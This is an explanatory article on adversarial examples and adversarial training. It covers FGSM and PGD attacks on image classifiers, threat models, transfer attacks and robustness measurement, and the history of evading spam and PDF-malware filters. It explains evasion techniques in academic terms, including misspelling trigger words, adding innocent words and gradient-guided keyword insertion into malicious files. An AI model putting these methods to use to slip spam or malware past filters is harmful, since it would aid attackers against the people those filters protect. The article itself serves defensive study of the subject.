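# Adversarial training: teaching AI models to withstand adversarial examples, and the security research it set off

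## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model harder to mislead. Developers alter training inputs so that the current version of the model gets them wrong, then train it to give the correct answers to the altered inputs. They repeat this throughout training because each round changes the model, and so changes which alterations cause errors.

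An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. The best-known one is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from Google, labelled the original correctly. The researchers then shifted the picture's colour values by about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, and the network labelled the result a gibbon, although a person cannot tell the two pictures apart. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, had introduced the term a year earlier. They altered a series of photographs so slightly that the pictures looked unchanged, and a leading network of the day labelled every one an ostrich.

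The plainest reason to study adversarial examples is that spammers, malware writers and advertisers gain when a filter misclassifies their material. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) add a reason that applies even when nobody is attacking the system. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the fault, but a deliberate search for failures may well find it.

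### Classifiers, loss and gradients

A classifier is a function that assigns an input to one of a fixed number of classes. An image classifier's input, x, is a list of numbers, with one brightness value per pixel for a grey picture and three per pixel (red, green and blue) for a colour one. The classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores depend on x and on the classifier's parameters, θ, which are adjustable numbers, often many millions of them.

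Most of the experiments on image classifiers use one of three public datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. The usual version of ImageNet contains more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

Training requires a measure of how wrong a model's answer is, called the loss, L(θ, x, y). It is a single number computed from the parameters θ, the input x and the correct label y. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

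The gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises or falls when that parameter increases slightly. Training moves the parameters a small step against the gradient, since that is the direction in which the loss falls fastest. Pardo (2020), in *Adversarial Examples*, a university lecture, writes the rule as

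θ_new = θ − η ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient and η sets the size of the step. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient efficiently, and training repeats the step until the loss stops improving.

An attacker can apply the same algorithm to the input by holding the parameters fixed and computing the gradient with respect to x. This gradient has one entry per colour value, and each entry shows whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss. As Inkawhich explains in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the programming library PyTorch, training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, while an attack adjusts the input to increase it. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in the direction that increases the loss, and projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small ones.

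Whether a change to an image fools a classifier depends far more on the change's direction than on its size. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to MNIST digits until a person could hardly read them, and classification accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large, designed to fool a particular network, reduced that network's accuracy to 0%.

Goodfellow and colleagues gave a simple explanation of why such small changes are enough. A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If the average size of a weight is m, an attacker who moves every input by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the total by ε × m × n. The shift grows with the number of inputs, even though no single input moves by more than ε. It is 4εm for a picture of four grey pixels and 3,072εm for a CIFAR-10 picture, which has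 3,072 colour values. Random noise produces a much smaller shift because its ups and downs mostly cancel. Real networks are not entirely linear, but the panda attack succeeds by treating them as if they were.

### Perturbation budgets

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal definition. For an input x with correct label y, an adversarial example is an input x + δ to which the classifier assigns a class other than y, where the change δ belongs to a permitted set Δ. Without this restriction on δ, an attacker could replace a photograph of a panda with one of a gibbon and count the answer "gibbon" as a success. Researchers therefore try to choose Δ so that the correct label of x + δ is still y.

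The usual way to do this is to cap the size of δ at a perturbation budget, ε. Two measures of size are common. The maximum norm (written ℓ∞) is the largest change to any single value. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the ordinary length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

A grey image of four pixels illustrates the difference between a maximum-norm budget of 0.1 and a Euclidean budget of 0.15. The pixels have brightness 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

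| Change to the four pixels | Maximum norm | Euclidean norm | Within maximum-norm budget of 0.1? | Within Euclidean budget of 0.15? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.05, −0.05, +0.05, −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | yes | yes |
| +0.10, −0.10, +0.10, −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | yes | no |
| +0.15, 0, 0, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | no | yes |

An attacker limited by the maximum norm can change every pixel at once, as long as no pixel changes much. If the limit is on the Euclidean norm instead, the attacker can make a large change in one place or small changes everywhere, but not both.

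Image files usually store each red, green and blue value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get the scale from 0 to 1. A maximum-norm budget of ε = 8/255 allows each colour value to move by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the full range. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, and a red value of 3 anything from 0 to 11, since values can't go below 0. Some papers use the 0-to-255 scale and write the same budget as ε = 8.

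Croce and colleagues adopted budgets of 8/255 in the maximum norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in the maximum norm for ImageNet. The two CIFAR-10 budgets are not interchangeable, because a change that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.7, more than three times the Euclidean budget. Researchers allow far larger budgets on MNIST, often 0.3 in the maximum norm, because its pixels are nearly all black or white and a reader can still make out the digit. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues pointed out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) that no classifier can withstand a maximum-norm budget above 0.5, because the attacker can then turn any picture into a uniform grey.

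These budgets have less to do with real attacks than one might hope. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel leaves it looking the same to a person, yet the numerical change can be far outside the budget. A malware writer needs the altered program only to run and do its damage, not to resemble the original. Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are a highly limited model of real threats. They defend the practice by arguing that a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer restrictions. That seems right, but passing the test does not establish that a system is secure.

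### Threat models and transfer

A budget defines what the attacker may change. A full threat model also includes the attacker's goal and knowledge. Researchers need a threat model even when they have no particular attacker in mind, because they cannot check a claim that a model is robust without specifying which attacks it should withstand.

Attackers' goals differ mainly in how specific they are. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose in advance, such as "ostrich". In some applications, only one kind of error matters. For example, a malware writer wants the model to classify a harmful program as harmless, not the reverse.

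*Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a US National Institute of Standards and Technology report by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, gives the standard terms for how much an attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters, and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and can at most submit inputs and observe the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between, where the attacker might know the network's design but not its parameters.

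Carlini and colleagues defend the assumption of white-box access with Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works. The assumption may seem unfair, since companies seldom publish the parameters of their filters, but a model that withstands attackers with full knowledge also withstands attackers with less. Testing only against less-informed attackers doesn't show that a model would withstand fully informed ones.

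Keeping a model's internals secret does little to stop an attacker. In one black-box method, the attacker queries the model repeatedly and uses its answers to work out which changes to the input help. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Another method relies on transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made against one model to succeed against another. The attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, computes gradients on it, and submits the resulting examples to the target.

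Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, attacked digit classifiers hosted on commercial services from Amazon and Google. They sent each service 800 queries and trained a simple substitute, a logistic regression model, on the answers. Amazon's classifier misclassified 96.19% of the adversarial examples made with the substitute, and Google's misclassified 88.94%. The changes to the digit images were large compared with those typically made to photographs.

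Transfer rates vary widely between models, though. In the same study, decision trees misclassified 47% to 89% of the examples made against other kinds of model, while a deep neural network misclassified 1% to 38%. Newer systems show a similar spread. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) describes attacks on models that match pictures with captions. Their average success rate on models other than the one attacked directly ranged from 47% to 71%, depending on which model supplied the gradients.

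### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every change δ in Δ, the set of changes the attacker is permitted to make, so an input doesn't count if even one of those changes causes an error.

A classifier can be accurate on clean images and fail completely under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests image classifiers with a fixed set of attacks called AutoAttack, includes an ordinary CIFAR-10 network for comparison. Its accuracy is 94.78% on clean images and 0% under attack at 8/255. A program that always answered "cat" would score 10% under attack, since a tenth of the test images are cats and no attacker could change its answer. Researchers report both figures because robustness alone is easy to achieve with a useless model such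 as this program.

Measuring robust accuracy is much harder than defining it. At a limit of 8/255, each colour value can take up to 17 levels, so a single CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 to the power of 3,072 permitted versions, a 3,780-digit number and far too many to try. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact answer is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, which means no known method does it efficiently in general. In practice, evaluators run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly.

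That count depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in several ways, always with a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| White-box, one gradient step | 56.1% |
| White-box, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| White-box, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| 7 steps, transferred from a separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| 7 steps, transferred from a copy trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |

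An evaluator who had run only the attack in the last row would have pronounced the network nearly immune.

Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. An attack that fails on an image may have been too weak to find an adversarial example that exists, so a better attack can lower the figure. No attack can raise it, because every success is an actual adversarial example. RobustBench records several such corrections. One network's score fell from 71.28% under AutoAttack to 64.20% when evaluators added examples transferred from the older network it was built on. Another's fell from 18.50% to 7.40% after evaluators restarted one of the attacks 30 times.

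A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a mathematical proof that no permitted change alters the answer. This bound is often very pessimistic, particularly for networks that were not trained with the proof in mind. For networks that were, it can nearly meet the measured upper bound. One network on the leaderboard, with a clean accuracy of 44.73%, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and a measured one of 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two.

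## Attacks on spam and malware filters, 2004 to 2013

Spammers were altering messages to get past machine-learning filters about a decade before researchers attacked deep networks. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), describe the two main tricks that spammers used. They disguised words that filters had learned to associate with spam, writing "vi@gra" instead of "Viagra", and added words that filters had learned to associate with legitimate mail.

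Both tricks exploited how the filters scored messages. A naive Bayes filter, the most popular kind, weights each word by the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. A word 20 times as common in spam has a weight of about +3.0, and a word more common in legitimate mail has a negative weight. The filter adds up the weights of the words in a message and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

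In an invented example, the threshold is 2.0 and the weights are 3.0 for "viagra", 1.2 for "free", 0.9 for "cheap", 0.7 for "offer", −0.6 for "meeting" and −0.5 for "thanks".

| Message | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| cheap viagra free offer | 5.8 | blocked |
| cheap vi@gra free offer | 2.8 | blocked |
| cheap vi@gra free offer meeting | 2.2 | blocked |
| cheap vi@gra free offer meeting thanks | 1.7 | delivered |

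The misspelling removes 3.0 from the score because "vi@gra" never occurred in the training data and so has no weight. The two innocent words lower the score further, enough for the message to pass the filter, and a human reader still sees an advertisement for cheap Viagra.

### Spam filtering as a game

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues modelled this contest as a game with costs on both sides. The filter's owner gains from correct decisions and loses from errors, and blocking a legitimate email costs 10 to 1,000 times as much as delivering a spam. The spammer gains 20 for each spam that gets through, but each change has a cost, such as 1 per added word. The spammer's best strategy is to find the lowest-cost changes that bring the email's score below the filter's threshold, and to make them only if they cost less than the gain.

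The filter's best reply is to work backwards. For an incoming message x′, it adds up the probabilities of all the original spams that the spammer would have turned into x′:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam)

The sum includes x′ only if the spammer would have sent it unaltered. A message that scores just under the threshold becomes more suspicious because disguised spam tends to end up there, while one just over it becomes less suspicious because a spammer could easily have disguised it and would have done so.

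Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. An ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spams. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, the ordinary filter missed all 481, while the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail. The adversary-aware filter did less well when the spammer replaced words with synonyms, missing 164 spams, but the ordinary filter missed 408.

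These results depend on generous assumptions. The filter was given the spammer's exact costs and strategy, and the spammer assumed the filter was an ordinary one. The researchers also let both sides adapt over many rounds, and the contest never settled. Innocent words that the spammer overused became signs of spam, so the spammer dropped them, and then they became useful again.

### Finding evasions by querying

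Real spammers seldom know a filter's weights, so Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) studied an attacker who can only send test messages to an account behind the filter and see which ones it blocks. The method starts from a legitimate message that gets through and counts each word difference between it and the spammer's ideal advertisement as one change. It then tries to undo changes one at a time, or to replace two changes with one different change, and keeps each step if the message still gets through.

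When no such step remains, the message has at most twice as many changes as the best possible evasion. The proof is by contradiction. If an evasion with fewer than half as many changes existed, its most useful change would lower the score by more than the two least useful changes in the current message combined. The method could then swap those two for that one, so it would not have stopped.

Lowd and Meek tested this attack on filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. With a list of 1,000 common words, the median attack on a naive Bayes filter changed 34 words and took about 25,000 queries. Against a maximum-entropy filter, a form of logistic regression, it changed 12 words and took about 10,000 queries. In 16% of runs against naive Bayes and 28% against maximum entropy, the attack could not start because it failed to find two nearly identical messages, one blocked and one delivered.

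Their work on good words aimed to find a list of innocent words that a spammer could reuse in millions of messages. Adding random dictionary words backfired because so many spammers had already used them. But with about 4,300 queries, an attacker could find 20 words that got half of the blocked spam past the maximum-entropy filter. Getting half past the naive Bayes filter took 59 words, found with about 3,100 queries. The maximum-entropy filter was easier to fool even though it was more accurate without an attack, when it missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. Its weights were more extreme, so each well-chosen word had a larger effect.

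The only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found was to retrain the filters on attacked messages. The attacks had got between 63% and almost 100% of previously blocked spam past the original filters. After retraining, the filters blocked about as much spam under attack as the originals had blocked without one. This comes close to adversarial training, but with one round instead of many. Lowd and Meek did not report searching again for words that would fool the retrained filters, and they could only hope that owners would retrain faster than spammers could find new lists of words.

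### Kinds of attack, and testing before deployment

Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, drew up a classification of attacks that later researchers built on. It has three dimensions. A causative attack alters the training data, while an exploratory attack leaves training alone and exploits the finished model. An integrity attack gets harmful input accepted, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. Finally, a targeted attack concerns one particular input and an indiscriminate attack any of a broad class. (This is a different sense of "targeted" from the one used for image classifiers.)

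The same group gave a spam example for each combination in *The security of machine learning* (2010). These are the examples for the first two dimensions:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Causative | Send harmless messages containing the words of a planned spam, so that the filter learns to accept them | Send spam full of ordinary words, so that the filter learns to block normal mail |
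| Exploratory | Disguise a spam so that it passes the trained filter | Flood someone's inbox with unwanted replies |

Spammers' word tricks are exploratory integrity attacks, and so are most of the adversarial examples made since. Security researchers usually call them evasion attacks. Causative attacks are now better known as data poisoning.

Defenders mostly practiced reactive security, responding to attacks after they happened. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, give the example of image spam. In 2005 spammers began putting their text inside pictures, where word filters could not read it. Filter makers responded with software that extracts text from images, spammers added noise to the pictures to defeat that software, and filter makers then trained classifiers on visual features. In proactive security, designers instead simulate attacks on their own system and fix the weaknesses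 they find before they deploy it. Proactive work can't foresee every attack, and Biggio and Roli accept that reacting may sometimes be more convenient and effective.

To compare systems under attack, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, proposed measuring performance repeatedly while increasing what the attacker may do, for example from 0 changed words to 50. The resulting graph is called a security evaluation curve. They applied the method to eight spam filters, built with two learning algorithms and four vocabulary sizes. The simulated attacker knew the filters' weights and changed the most influential words first. Without an attack, the filters performed so similarly that a designer could have picked any of them. Under attack, they all fell to zero performance, but the number of changed words needed ranged from 30 to 50.

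### Gradient attacks on malware detectors

Because these spam filters are linear, an attacker can simply rank the words by weight. Some researchers hoped that nonlinear classifiers, in which the effect of one feature depends on the others, would be safer. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files succeeded on only 0.025% of the files. But the attack was suited to linear classifiers, so its failure was weak evidence that the detector could withstand attacks designed for nonlinear ones.

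Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, designed such an attack, with Šrndić and Laskov among the co-authors. Let g(x) be the detector's score for a file x, positive for malicious and negative for harmless. Starting from a malicious file x⁰, the attacker solves

minimise g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

where d measures the distance between two files and d_max is the attacker's budget. The algorithm computes the gradient of g with respect to the file's features and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score. If the step goes beyond the budget, the algorithm moves the file back to the edge of the permitted region. It repeats this until the score stops falling. PGD attacks on image classifiers follow the same procedure. The attacker keeps going after the score turns negative because the defender could catch a file that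 has only just crossed the boundary by adjusting the threshold slightly.

The researchers tested the attack on detectors that count about 100 keywords in a PDF file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF can corrupt the file, so they let the attacker only add keywords. Their simplest target was a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates two classes with the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to evade it. Nonlinear SVMs resisted somewhat better but also failed. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on just 100 files that the detector had labelled.

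Neural networks at first seemed much more robust, largely because of a weakness in the first attack. g was almost flat over large regions, so the gradient was close to zero and the algorithm stopped after a few steps. The researchers then added a second term to the objective, which pulled the file towards known harmless files. This gave the algorithm a direction to follow where g was flat, and many more attacks succeeded.

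According to *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), these were the first results to show that attackers could evade nonlinear malware detectors. Šrndić and Laskov later used the same attack to show that such detectors were vulnerable after all. In their conclusion, Biggio, Corona and colleagues mention adding the generated attacks to the training set as one possible defence, though they did not test it. They warn that better security would probably mean more false alarms.

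### Early training for the worst case

Other researchers had already built an attacker into the training objective. The underlying principle, now known as the minimax rule, comes from statistics. In the 1940s, Abraham Wald proposed choosing the decision rule whose largest possible expected loss is smallest.

Amir Globerson and Sam Roweis applied this principle to classifiers in *Nightmare at Test Time* (2006). In their model, an opponent deletes a fixed number of features from each example, choosing those whose deletion most increases the classifier's loss, and training minimises the resulting loss. Suppose a spam message contains three words with weights of 3.0, 0.5 and 0.5, and the threshold is again 2.0. It scores 4.0, but deleting the first word leaves 1.0 and the spam gets through. If the weights were 1.5 each, the score would be 4.5, and deleting any one word would still leave 3.0.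 Training against deletions therefore favours classifiers that spread their weight over many features.

Huan Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Shie Mannor showed in 2009 that a familiar technique can have the same effect as training for the worst case. Regularisation adds a penalty for large weights to the training loss, usually to stop a model from fitting accidents in its training data. For an example x with label y, equal to +1 or −1, a linear SVM with weights w and offset b has the loss

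max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b))

An attacker who may change x by at most ε can lower y(w·x + b) by at most ε‖w‖*, where ‖w‖* measures the size of the weights and depends on the norm used to limit the change. If the limit is on the maximum norm, ‖w‖* is the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the bound is the same ε × m × n as in Goodfellow and colleagues' account of linear units. If the limit is on the Euclidean norm, ‖w‖* is the Euclidean length of w.

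Now suppose that the attacker has a total budget c to divide among all the training examples, and that no flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly. The attacker can do no better than to spend the whole budget on one example that the classifier already gets wrong, which raises the total loss by exactly c‖w‖*. Minimising the worst-case loss is then the same as minimising

Σ max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)) + c‖w‖*

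which is an ordinary SVM loss with a penalty on the weights. As Biggio and Roli point out, choosing a penalty thus amounts to assuming a particular kind of worst-case noise. The result is convenient because the defender never has to generate an attack. The equivalence is less exact when every example has its own budget, as in most work on images, because the penalty then falls inside each example's max(0, …). Deep networks have no comparable general formula, so the min-max training introduced for them in 2017 relies on a search for damaging inputs.

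### The dispute over 2014

Biggio and Roli date the first work on adversarial attacks to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004. Many papers on deep networks treat 2014 as the start, which Biggio and Roli call the primary misconception about the field. They point to a 2007 workshop at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, as evidence that a research community already existed. They also argue that researchers on deep networks rediscovered several earlier methods, including substitute models and attacks by projected gradients. They see even adversarial training as not very different from what Dalvi and colleagues did. That comparison fits the repeated version of the 2004 game, which involved retraining on attacked messages, better than the single-round version, which only recalculated probabilities.

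Biggio and Roli have a stake in the matter because they wrote several of the earlier papers, but the publication dates support their account. Attacks on learning systems in general may have begun even before 2004, since Tsutomu Matsumoto and colleagues fooled fingerprint readers with artificial fingers in 2002. *Adversarial Machine Learning: A 20-Year Survey* (Tekeste, Al-Hussaeni and colleagues, 2026) still describes the 2014 date as a widespread misconception.

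The work on deep networks added something new, in that Szegedy and colleagues changed photographs in ways people could not see, whereas anyone inspecting a spam message or malware file could find the changes. Biggio and Roli acknowledge that this discovery came from a different question, about what deep networks learn, and that Szegedy and colleagues had expected to find visible changes to the objects or backgrounds. Biggio and Roli deny that tiny changes are what matters for security, because a real attacker will change the input as much as necessary, within the available limits, to make the model confidently wrong.

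## Training on one-step adversarial examples, 2013 to 2017

Szegedy and colleagues solved a separate optimisation problem for every photograph they altered. Given an image x and a wrong label t, such as "ostrich", they wanted the smallest change r that would make the network answer t, with every pixel value still between 0 and 1. That is very hard to solve directly for a deep network, so they used an easier problem:

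minimise c‖r‖ + L(θ, x + r, t)

The first term keeps the change small, and the second is low when the network gives the label t. If the constant c is too large, the altered input doesn't fool the network, and if c is too small, the change is bigger than necessary. The attacker has to search for the value of c that gives the smallest successful change, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) explains. Testing each value requires a full run of L-BFGS, a general-purpose algorithm that uses successive gradients to estimate how a function curves.

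Szegedy and colleagues also trained a small MNIST network on a mixture of ordinary digits and these adversarial examples. Its test error on unaltered digits was below 1.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues later wrote that nobody had shown this procedure to improve on dropout, a common technique that randomly switches off units during training. They said this was partly because generating the examples took too much computation to allow extensive experiments.

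In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) timed attacks on a laptop. For one MNIST network, L-BFGS took more than 4 seconds per image and the one-step FGSM took 20 milliseconds. At those speeds, attacking all 60,000 MNIST training images once would take nearly three days with L-BFGS and 20 minutes with FGSM. Adversarial training needs fresh examples on every pass through the data, and a network may need a hundred passes.

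### The linear explanation

FGSM came out of Goodfellow and colleagues' argument that adversarial examples exist because deep networks are too linear. Researchers had previously suspected that the networks were too nonlinear or had fitted their training data too closely, in which case adversarial examples would be isolated points scattered among correctly classified ones, like the rational numbers among the reals.

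In a linear classifier with 10,000 inputs, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, an attacker who can change every input by up to 0.01 can shift the score by as much as 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1 (change per input × weight size × number of inputs). If each input instead changes by +0.01 or −0.01 at random, the shift has a standard deviation of only 0.01 × 0.01 × √10,000 = 0.01. The attacker's change therefore shifts the score 100 times as far as typical random noise of the same size, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

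Deep networks are nonlinear, but their designers make many of the parts nearly linear to make training easier. The popular rectified linear unit, for example, outputs a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected an attack designed for linear models to work on deep networks too.

Several of their experiments support this account. When they moved an MNIST digit further in the FGSM direction, the model kept misclassifying it over a wide range of ε, which would not happen if adversarial examples were isolated points. They also tested a simple linear classifier on a deep network's adversarial examples. When both models were wrong, the two gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. This would help explain why adversarial examples transfer between models, since models that have learned similar weights should fail in similar directions. The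 agreement is not conclusive, though, because a radial basis function network, which responds only near particular points and is far from linear, gave the deep network's wrong digit 54.3% of the time. Guessing among the nine wrong digits would give about 11%.

The attack follows from treating the loss as linear near x:

L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + δ·∇ₓL(θ, x, y)

Under a maximum-norm budget, the attacker can choose each entry of δ separately. The approximate loss is highest when every entry has size ε and the same sign as the matching entry of the gradient, which gives

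x_adv = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

If the gradient of the loss for four pixels is 0.8, −0.1, 0.3 and −2.0, and ε is 0.1, the attack changes the pixels by +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1. The predicted rise in the loss is 0.1 × (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 2.0) = 0.32. The attacker needs only one gradient computation, but the prediction is accurate only if the loss is close to linear over a change of this size.

### An exact case: logistic regression

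For logistic regression the approximation costs nothing, because FGSM finds the most damaging change exactly. With labels y = +1 or −1, the ordinary loss is

L = ln(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b)))

The quantity y(w·x + b) is called the margin. It is positive when the classifier is right, and the loss falls as it grows, so the attacker wants to make it as small as possible. As with the linear SVM, the attacker can lower it by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The change that does so is δ = −εy sign(w). The worst-case loss is therefore

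L_adv = ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

(The version printed by Goodfellow and colleagues has the correct sign only for y = +1.)

This resembles L1 regularisation, which adds a penalty λ‖w‖₁ to the ordinary loss, but here the penalty is inside the logarithm. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, ε‖w‖₁ is 1. The table below compares what the attack adds to the loss with what an L1 penalty adds when λ = ε.

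| Margin before the attack | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Added by the attack | Added by the L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2.127 | 3.049 | 0.922 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 1.313 | 0.620 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.313 | 0.186 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.004 | 1 |

Once the classifier is correct with high confidence, the attack adds almost nothing to the loss, so adversarial training has little further effect on the weights. The L1 penalty, however, stays just as large, and it overestimates the damage from an attack even more in deep networks. When Goodfellow and colleagues applied L1 regularisation to the first layer of an MNIST network, even a λ of 0.0025 was too large and left the network with over 5% error on its training data. Adversarial training of such networks worked well with ε = 0.25, a hundred times larger.

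Adversarial training can't make a linear model resist adversarial examples, however. A logistic regression model trained to distinguish 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6% on ordinary images and 99% on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25. To resist such changes, a model has to give a constant answer near each training image and different answers elsewhere, which no linear function can do. A network with a hidden layer can represent such a function if it has enough units, though training may not find it.

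### Results on MNIST

To train deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues combined the loss on each ordinary image with the loss on its FGSM version:

αL(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)L(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y)

They set α to 0.5, so the two parts counted equally, and didn't try other values because the first guess worked well enough. The training gradient treats each adversarial example as fixed, because the sign function used to create it is flat almost everywhere. The network therefore learns from the current adversarial examples without anticipating how the attacker will react when its parameters change.

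They tested the method on a maxout network, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its inputs. As a control, they trained networks on digits with random noise of the same maximum size as the adversarial changes.

| Training data | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Digits with each pixel moved by +ε or −ε at random | 86.2% | 97.3% |
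| Digits with each pixel moved by a random amount between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Ordinary digits and FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

Training on noise barely helped because, as in the linear example, noise seldom moves an image far in a direction that affects its classification, and some noise makes the image easier to classify. The adversarially trained network still misclassified more than one digit in six under attack, usually with high confidence, so a system that passed uncertain cases to a person would have missed most of these errors.

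Adversarial training also improved accuracy on unaltered digits. A larger version of the network, with 1,600 units per layer, had an error rate of 1.14% after ordinary training and an average of 0.782% over five runs of adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues presented this improvement as a main benefit of the method, which discouraged the network from fitting chance patterns in its training data.

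Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues got much worse results from training on FGSM examples. Their own attack, DeepFool, repeatedly approximates the classifier as linear and moves the image to the nearest decision boundary. It typically found changes about a fifth the size of FGSM's. They took networks already trained normally and trained them for five more passes on adversarial examples alone. With DeepFool examples, the average change needed to fool the MNIST networks rose by 50%. With FGSM examples, robustness sometimes fell, and one MNIST network's clean error rose from 1% to 4.4%. The researchers blamed the size of the FGSM changes, some of which could turn one digit into another. Their extra training also left out ordinary images, which Goodfellow and colleagues had included, so the two results don't contradict each other.

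MNIST is an unusually easy dataset to defend. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that more than 80% of the pixels in an average digit are pure black or white, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 therefore undoes most changes of up to 0.3, a shortcut that isn't available for photographs. An ordinary network with this rounding step and no adversarial training had at most 11.4% error under a multi-step attack.

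### One-step training on ImageNet

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) were the first to use adversarial training on ImageNet, in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They trained Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, on 50 machines that each processed 32 images at a time. In each group of 32, they replaced 16 images with adversarial versions and gave these a weight of 0.3 in the loss, compared with 1 for ordinary images. Over about 150,000 training steps, they generated more than 100 million adversarial images, which would have been infeasible with L-BFGS.

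Their attack was a variant of FGSM. It takes one step towards the class that the network considers least likely, y_LL, rather than away from the correct class:

x_adv = x − ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

They drew ε at random for each image, up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, because networks trained with a single ε became robust only to that ε. These are the accuracies with ε = 16:

| Attack | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
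|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| 20 steps towards the least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| 20 steps away from the correct class | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The network lost less than four points of accuracy against the one-step attack, but it was not meaningfully better than an ordinary network against multi-step attacks with the same budget. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on multi-step examples, but this took a lot of computation, produced no robustness and lowered clean accuracy. They suspected that much larger networks were necessary. Mądry and colleagues later made multi-step training work on smaller images with PGD.

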